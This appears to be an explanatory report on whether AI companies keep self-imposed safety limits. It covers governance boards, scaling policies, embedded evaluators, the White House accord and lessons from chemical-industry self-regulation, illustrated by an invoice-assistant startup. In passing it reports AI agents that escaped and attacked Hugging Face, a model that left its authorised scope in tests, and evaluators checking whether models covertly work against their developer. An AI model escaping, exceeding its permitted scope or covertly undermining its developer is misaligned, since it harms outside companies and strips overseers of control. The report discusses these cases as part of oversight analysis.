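William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he looks for rules that would still work if he were wrong, biased or deliberately manipulated. He began thinking about this while OpenAI was drafting its rules for severe risks. By his account, the first draft did not commit OpenAI to withholding a model at the highest risk level, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. OpenAI added a commitment after staff objected, but the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

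He proposes eight principles:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority for risky decisions, and at least involve people without a conflict of interest.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. When racing a rival, write down the conditions for stopping.
4. Keep checking how close the race really is.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for the rival to win against the risks of racing.
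6. Seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation.
7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your principles. The safest default is then to leave.

The second is the easiest to turn into numbers. Saunders would not accept benefits of only 1.1 times the costs, but might accept ten times if he were confident that the estimates weren't wrong by that much. Suppose the builder of the invoice assistant expects a looser cap to save clients $11,000 worth of time a month and cost them $10,000 in fraud. If fraud turned out to be 20% higher than expected, the change would do more harm than good. A builder that wants the change can easily make an error that large in its own favour.

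In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, examines how people talk themselves into such decisions. He judges a style of argument by how hard it is to misuse it to defend something one had already decided for other reasons. A style of argument that can justify anything gives no support to any particular conclusion.

For example, the founders might say, "If we don't grow, a less careful rival will take our clients." That would justify raising the cap, but it would equally justify letting the assistant add payees again, dropping the 24-hour delay on payments and selling the mailbox data. Failing Buterin's test doesn't make the argument false, since the rival may really be less careful. But the founders would need another reason that applied to the cap and not to the other limits.

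Buterin recommends adopting firm principles that override clever reasoning and avoiding incentives that distort it. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up the most advanced fully autonomous AI. The invoice assistant's founders can't easily avoid their incentives, since their investors have already set the target of 2,000 clients, so they will have to rely more on fixed rules.

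### Does the argument work?

The case for limiting oneself has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders' judgement bends towards their interests.
2. They cannot detect this from the inside.
3. The company's future leaders may be worse.
4. Therefore, limits on a builder should not depend on its goodwill.

Saunders asserts a version of the first premise, that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't think critically enough about its dangers. He cites no research, but bargaining experiments support a similar claim. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes several. In one, pairs of participants read the same material from a Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver, and then tried to agree on a settlement. When participants learned which side they were on before reading, 28% of pairs failed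 to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so the difference came from reading the evidence with a side to defend.

These experiments were short and involved small sums. Founders' reputations may make them more careful, but founders also have far more money at stake and years to get used to their own point of view. The result makes the first premise likely when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in most decisions about rare harms.

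On the second premise, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American. Some participants had rated themselves better than average on qualities such as dependability, and most of them still insisted that their ratings were accurate or even too modest after reading how this bias works. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012) that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

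But the premise is too strong. In Babcock and Loewenstein's account, telling participants about the bias did not reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. People seem unable to find their bias through introspection, yet a simple procedure can reduce its effects. Before voting to raise the cap, the builder's staff could each write down the best case against it. This would take little effort and be worth doing even alongside binding limits.

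The third premise requires only that a change of leadership be reasonably likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that control of the company changes, whether through a sale, a rescue by investors or a founder's departure. The chance that the same people are still in charge after three years is then 0.7³, or about 34%. Some successors will be better than the founders, and a binding limit will frustrate them needlessly. But making a good successor wait a month to change a rule does less harm than having no rule to stop a bad one, who could lose other people's money.

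A limit should not depend on the builder's goodwill alone if a mistake would hurt outsiders and be hard to undo. Goodwill is enough for something like the tone of draft emails, which clients can see and correct, and relying on it is much less trouble.

### Four tests of a limit

A builder can judge how much a limit depends on the builder's own goodwill by asking who can change it, who can see a breach, what the builder loses by breaching it, and whether it still applies under a new owner. The table compares a policy page, a contract term and an outside trustee on these four questions. An outside trustee is a person or organisation that holds some power over the company on behalf of others.

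| Test | Policy page | Contract term | Outside trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The builder, at any time | Builder and client together, unless the terms let the builder act alone | The trustee must agree |
| Who can see a breach? | Often only the builder's staff | The client, if it affects the client's account or the client may inspect records | The trustee, if it has access to records |
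| What does a breach cost? | Bad publicity, and sometimes action by a regulator | Compensation, if the client sues and the builder can pay | Whatever powers the trustee has, such as blocking a release |
| Does it survive a new owner? | Only if the new owner keeps it | Usually, if the buyer takes over the whole company | Yes, if the founding document binds successors |

Contract terms vary widely in strength. Many software contracts let the seller change the terms by giving notice, so they bind the seller little more than a policy page does. A sale of the business can weaken even a good contract if the buyer takes the software and customer list but not the company's obligations.

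The difference between a published policy and a contract mattered in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the company's published principles for Claude did not govern its military models, so the limits in dispute were contractual.

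A trustee can also be weak if the company can replace it or stop paying it. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, written by people who work on the body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, recommends irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and removal only for cause. It also recommends that such bodies publish their decisions with reasons and make clear which are binding. Irrevocable funding and fixed terms make the trustee hard to remove, and published decisions let outsiders see when the company ignores it.

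### Limits for a very small company

The invoice assistant's builder has nine people, and a company of five could adopt the same limits. None of them requires a new institution.

**The bank controls the cap.** Owners already lift the cap in the bank's app. The builder also arranges for the bank to refuse changes from anyone else, including the builder, however many complaints it gets. This does well on all four tests, and the bank would also refuse changes from a new owner of the builder's company.

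**Each client's permission to access their mailbox expires when the company is sold, unless the client renews it.** The mail provider would not know about a sale, so permission should also expire every 90 days. A new owner could then read the mail for at most 90 days without asking the client.

**The contract forbids selling client data.** Only a client's signature can change this term, and a breach entitles each client to a refund of twelve months' fees. That is $1,080 per client, or $540,000 for all 500, which equals the builder's revenue for a year. But a company that sells data because it is running out of money won't be able to pay the refunds. The builder should therefore also delete its copies of old messages, so that neither it nor a later owner can sell them.

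**An outside accountant can delay the loosening of a safety limit for 30 days and tell the clients why.** This applies to any safety limit the builder still controls, such as the ceiling on payments across all clients. The builder pays the accountant $6,000 in advance for a year and can't end the arrangement early without a serious reason. A 90-day delay would use up more than a third of the builder's remaining cash, but a 30-day delay would use an eighth, which the founders may be willing to risk.

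The accountant is the least reliable of these protections. Someone who works with nine friendly people for a year may come to see things their way, and will probably want the contract renewed. Paying in advance doesn't solve that. A single fixed term would help, and so would letting the clients choose the next accountant.

### Hall's criticism of AI constitutions

In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document about the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, and called it a constitution. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, praises the document as thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. He compares the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and press freedom. Nothing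 bound Frederick's successors to his values, and a company's culture may not outlast a takeover either.

He takes three requirements from the history of constitutions. First, power must be divided, as it was among Rome's consuls, senate and assemblies. Second, limits must be self-enforcing, meaning that powerful people lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. After England's revolution of 1688, for example, the king needed Parliament's consent for taxes and had reason to fear removal. Third, the institutions must outlast the people who created them.

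One reply is that Hall expects the document to do a job it was not written for. It guides a model's behaviour, and a well-behaved model can restrain a company to some extent. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Hall answers that Anthropic could retrain Claude to approve of anything the company does. That is correct, but retraining takes time and involves staff who might object, so the instruction still provides some restraint.

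Publication also has some value because it makes changes easier to notice. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* observes that the constitution has been discussed so widely that it will appear in the training data of later models, which will detect changes Anthropic makes to it. The public can also compare versions. But noticing a change doesn't prevent it, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

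Hall also considers the reply that companies already have boards, shareholders and legal duties. He thinks these may fail if AI lets a company outmanoeuvre its regulators and rivals. This worry applies to a handful of large developers. The invoice assistant's builder will never be able to outmanoeuvre its bank, and existing law can restrain it much more effectively.

Suzanne Nossel shares much of Hall's criticism in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, but she focuses on users. She objects that they have no right to an explanation or an appeal, and that no outsider reviews the company's choices. Nossel sits on Meta's Oversight Board, whose powers she concedes are "sharply limited". Hall uses the same board as an example of enforcement by contract, and discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta.

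As a first step, he proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board's own vote or a petition from employees could delay any release by 90 days pending independent review. This would do better on the four tests than a published document if the company could not appoint and dismiss members at will.

### Locked-in mistakes and lost customers

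A limit that a builder can't easily change may turn out to be wrong. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make Anthropic's document difficult to amend, because the document is at best a second draft on extremely hard questions. The paper suggests a lighter commitment, in which Anthropic would always consult a named employee and the latest version of its model about changes, and say publicly if it overruled either of them.

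This is a good solution when the builder doesn't yet know what the rule should be. A builder that knows which direction is dangerous can make the rule easy to tighten and slow to loosen. The builder of the invoice assistant could lower the ceiling on payments across all clients in a minute during a fraud, but would have to wait 30 days to raise it. If the ceiling was too low and drove away ten clients during the wait, the builder would lose $900 a month in fees, a tolerable price for protection against a fault that could cost clients $480,000 in 15 minutes. Limits can also expire after a year unless the builder and its clients renew them, but a builder should not let its most important limit lapse just when its cash runs out.

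The fear of losing to rivals is harder to answer. Hall gives three replies. Good limits might reassure researchers and so help a company recruit them. The first company to accept outside oversight could embarrass others into following. A company could also promise to accept outside review once its main competitors do the same. The first two replies are plausible, but he offers little evidence for them beyond England's success after 1688, which had many causes. The third avoids any disadvantage but leaves the company unbound until its competitors agree, which they may never do.

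Saunders is more useful here because he treats the race as a claim to check. In his sense, people are racing when they justify something harmful by saying the world is better off if they win. The invoice assistant's founders should therefore find out whether the rival's product really lacks a cap, and how many clients have left because of their own cap. If three out of 500 have left, the founders are mostly afraid of something that hasn't happened. If eighty have left, they have a real problem, and might ask the bank to impose the same cap on every company that uses its connection, which would remove the rival's advantage.

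### Whom to trust instead

Someone who distrusts their own judgement has no particular reason to trust anyone else's. In *The Possibility of Limited Government* (Cato Unbound, 2008), the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay argues that a constitution relies on the government to enforce limits on itself, so the people in power can undo any rule that gets in their way. If a company appoints a trustee to enforce its limits, someone has to check that the trustee does so, and then someone has to check that person.

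Governments can't simply take over the job of setting limits. Abiri argues that only public institutions can legitimately settle questions such as whether AI should help choose bombing targets, but in the dispute he uses as an example, a government department wanted fewer limits than the company did. A Lawfare article likewise predicts that regulators will try to rewrite AI constitutions to favour particular values.

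The political scientist Michael Munger replied to de Jasay that a constitution can build conflicts of interest into its institutions by separating their powers, according to Cato Unbound (2008). Nobody then has to be trustworthy, as long as the people who check one another want different things. Hume saw something similar in the House of Commons, which was strong enough to take over the whole British government. He thought it held back because most members would have lost personally, partly because the king could offer them paid posts. Critics called this corruption, and Hume accepted that some of it was necessary, so the interests that restrain power need not be admirable.

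This makes it easier to choose a trustee, but it doesn't solve de Jasay's problem completely, because people with different interests can still make a deal. The invoice assistant's builder wants more payments to go through, its bank wants to avoid fraud claims, and its clients want to keep their money. The bank is a good choice to enforce the cap even if its managers are no more honest than the builder's. It would be a poor choice if it earned a fee on every payment.

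## Have self-imposed limits held?

The largest AI companies loosened some of their self-imposed limits and kept others when the limits began to cost them money or weaken their market position. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge of its business, several companies had published conditions for stopping their own work, and some had refused certain uses of their technology.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

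When OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it left control with a nonprofit board whose duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. The first investors agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a share sale that OpenAI was arranging for them at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. Musk had once told his colleagues that their greatest power was their ability to leave. In 2023 employees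 used that power to overturn the decision of the board whose job was to restrain the company.

The directors may not have been enforcing a safety limit. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust and was unrelated to the safety of the company's products. The case still shows that a legal power to dismiss someone is of little use when the staff and the main investor side with that person.

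In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in return for shares. The company said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. An investment round of up to $40 billion would shrink if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

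The restructuring that followed in October gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company and let it keep the power to appoint and remove directors. It also ended the caps on investors' returns. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Attorney General describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" that won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Nonprofit control, which OpenAI had been ready to give up, survived in a weaker form, probably because outsiders could block the change.

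Thirteen months later the same attorney general sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes its reply that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The state is seeking far more than the nonprofit board achieved in 2023. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question.

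### Promises that depend on rivals

Google's limit on weapons lasted almost seven years. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the removal by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The list was a policy page, so Google could remove it without anyone else's consent.

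Two months later, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model must have before release. The company may now adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. It does not appear to have used the exception so far. These conditions provide some protection, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

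Anthropic had made a stronger promise. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and later described it as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy had an exception from the start. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding.

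In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise, mainly citing a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the limit before facing its main reason for doing so. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

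Williams and Freund report a second reason, which applies to much smaller companies too. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level would require very expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The invoice assistant's builder would create the same incentive if it had to halt all payments whenever its own staff classed an incident as serious. Staff would soon class very few incidents that way. A safer trigger is one an outsider can count, such as three wrong payments in a day.

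The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing protections but changes what it promises for future ones. Previously, Anthropic promised a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less. Now it promises a lower level and will raise it if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting its models against theft by governments has become a recommendation to the whole industry. In return, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

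Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and that dropping it openly was the most honest option. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless.

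The argument from honesty convincingly defends Anthropic's conduct in 2026. It is less reassuring to anyone who relied on the promise, because it implies that Anthropic should not have made it. Williams and Freund also suggest limits that would have put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for the most capable models. Anthropic could have adopted those at the same time. The appeal to careless rivals, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made in some form, does badly on Buterin's test because it would justify dropping almost any limit.

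Most frontier AI safety policies can be changed by the companies that wrote them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies published by December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting a model's release, eight had conditions for halting its development, and six had both. All 12 had provisions for updating the policy. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more revisions between February and July 2026.

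A California law, SB 53, has made such policies harder to ignore. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them if they don't. But developers can still change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons, so a company can avoid a fine by loosening its framework before it would breach it.

### Limits that companies kept

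OpenAI's rules seem to have affected what it did in August 2026. Its framework requires safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level of danger while the model is still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also suspended one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

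The 11-day halt to training followed in September. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These delays were costly because every week matters in this market. But they came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so fear of lawsuits and further embarrassment may have influenced OpenAI as much as the framework did. OpenAI also decided for itself when to end each pause. If Rodriguez is right that OpenAI released Astra even though testers could not tell whether the model was safe, then it overrode one warning and heeded another within weeks.

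Anthropic's refusal of two military uses is a clearer case, because the limit was already in place when an outsider tried to remove it. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would discourage other military contractors from using its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department applied the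 label. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

Anthropic had dropped its pause promise that same week. It may have kept the two military limits because they were specific, so everyone would have known if it had given way, while "acceptable" risk was a matter of judgement. Another possible reason is that losing a customer, even a powerful one, takes away a known amount of revenue, whereas a long pause could make a developer fall behind the leaders. Two decisions by one company can't settle which reason mattered more, but both reasons suggest that a product builder should write narrow limits and work out beforehand what it would lose by keeping them.

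### Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Anthropic has a permanent outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and may choose a growing share of Anthropic's directors, rising to a majority. The directors they have chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who was appointed in May 2025. Anthropic said in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust made up most of the board.

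The February policy gave the trust another role. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models, the trust and the board must both approve the risk report, according to Williams and Freund. A check makes sense there because the argument is so convenient for the company. But there is no public sign that the trust has ever stopped a release, and it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pause promise. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

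Meta's Oversight Board has a longer public record. It began work in 2020, funded by Meta through an irrevocable trust. Its decisions on individual posts and accounts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not. In May 2021 the board upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite penalty. Meta then replaced it with a two-year suspension.

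The board had much less influence in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts but can change the rules for billions of posts without its approval. This difference matters for a builder appointing an outside check. The invoice assistant's accountant has some power over rules, because they can delay the loosening of a safety limit.

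### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Both spoke of giving evaluators access like an employee's. Such access would be a considerable improvement, because an outsider who only tests a finished model can't see how the company trained it or what staff worried about.

In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists quickly proposed that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and receive payment that does not depend on their findings.

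Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet these conditions. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already has a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic then chose METR, a nonprofit, and announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports. They won't see user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't block publication but can ask METR to remove information in a few categories the two agreed on beforehand.

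OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that training run |
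| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Critics say this falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal chat. If employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

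Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Readers will at least know where the gaps are, which is more than most company reports offer. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but insists that it breaks the September pledge. He seems right so far, though OpenAI calls this a first phase.

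Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals make work harder for evaluators who depend on candid conversations.

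### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

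The accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who tests it and negotiate the terms of the testing.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make broken promises easier to see. A company that misses one faces no fine, only bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure.

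ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord commits companies to less than Altman promised two weeks earlier, so a company can meet its terms and still fall short of his promise.

### Scorecards

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, including outside testing and research on risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score what each company had disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

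Some of those zeros may belong to companies that had good security but didn't describe it, since the scores depend on what companies disclosed. A company with poor security could also score well. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and its agents attacked Hugging Face the following year. The study also didn't include companies that made no commitments for comparison, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

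The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades safety practices more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In the Winter 2025 edition, reviewers assessed eight developers and gave none of them better than a C+. Such grades depend partly on the reviewers' own views about AI risk, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more. But both scorecards show wide differences between companies, so judging promises company by company is more informative than judging the industry as a whole.

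### The chemical industry's promises

Other industries have made similar promises for longer, and governments kept records of what happened. In 1989, five years after Bhopal, the main association of US chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its first decade, the programme had no outside inspectors and no clear penalties.

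Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Using data on about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, they compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of similar-sized facilities in the same industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want the good name but do not intend to do the work.

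Later research partly complicates this. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they estimated that it made accidents about 69% less likely. Members may have followed the codes where doing so also protected themselves, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

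Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines what makes companies keep commitments to police themselves. It uses records from US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had reported their own violations to the government and made such a commitment. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were less likely to improve. Regulators did not assign inspections at random, so some of the difference may come from which facilities they chose to watch.

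### Who pays the auditor?

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

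Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For about half the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned the auditor at random;
- they paid a fixed fee from a central fund;
- a second team repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy.

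Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Pollution is an outcome measure, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the plants in the new system were simply better run. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, so the repeat measurements may have mattered as much as having someone other than the client pay the auditor.

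### What carries over to AI companies

The White House accord looks a lot like early Responsible Care, with public commitments but no penalties or regular government inspections. The chemical industry's record suggests that companies will probably keep the commitments that also protect themselves, such as preventing attacks by their agents that could lead to lawsuits. They are less likely to spend heavily on preventing harms that fall mostly on strangers. Short and Toffel's result suggests that the accord would work better if an authority also inspected the companies.

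The arrangements for evaluators have most of the features that failed in Gujarat. AI companies choose their evaluators and set the terms of access, and Anthropic pays one of its evaluators. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. That would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but a nonprofit would still know that the company could decline to invite it back.

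The Gujarat remedy is hard to copy exactly. Air particle levels are measured in a standard unit against a legal limit, and a second team can check the first team's reading. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will deceive its developer. Random assignment also needs a large supply of qualified auditors, and only a handful of small groups can do this work for the most advanced models. If the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, outcome data cannot show that an evaluator was too lenient.

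Small product builders are in some ways more like the Gujarat plants, because there are many of them and their harms are often easy to count. Suppose 200 companies use the same bank's payment connection. The bank could charge each one $6,000 a year, or $1.2 million in total. It could then assign each company an accountant at random and have a second accountant recheck a fifth of the records. The accountant assigned to the invoice assistant would then have no reason to please its founders.

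### Why the visible cases mislead

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their limits. Suppose 20 limits become expensive to keep, and companies keep ten and break ten. If journalists report nine of the broken limits and only three of the kept ones, readers who judge by those 12 cases will conclude that companies break such limits 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

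The bias can also run the other way, because companies announce their own restraint and have good reason to hide breaches. If companies hid six of the ten breaches and publicised nine of the promises they kept, only four of the 13 visible cases (31%) would be breaches. Nobody knows which bias is larger for AI companies. Pauses at OpenAI became public because OpenAI announced them, and Google's change was easy to notice because the old page had been public for years.

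The other 80 promises would not appear in either count, and some may have done the most good. If a contract forbids selling client data, a manager may never propose the sale, so there is no decision to report. A fairer study would follow every promise companies made in a given year to see whether it became costly and what happened next. Wang and colleagues did part of this by scoring all eight commitments for all 16 companies, but they could see only what the companies chose to disclose.

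## From answers to a launch decision

Companies use several kinds of document to connect the answers to questions like these four with a launch decision. The documents differ mainly in what the team must show and who can refuse the launch.

### Safety plans, frameworks and safety cases

In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, recommends the simplest of these documents, a written safety plan. The plan briefly describes the system, lists what could go wrong and says what the team will do about each problem. The team might change the design, have another part of the system compensate, or prepare to notice the failure and respond. A reviewer then asks whether the plan covers everything that might go wrong, including surprises, and whether the remedies make sense.

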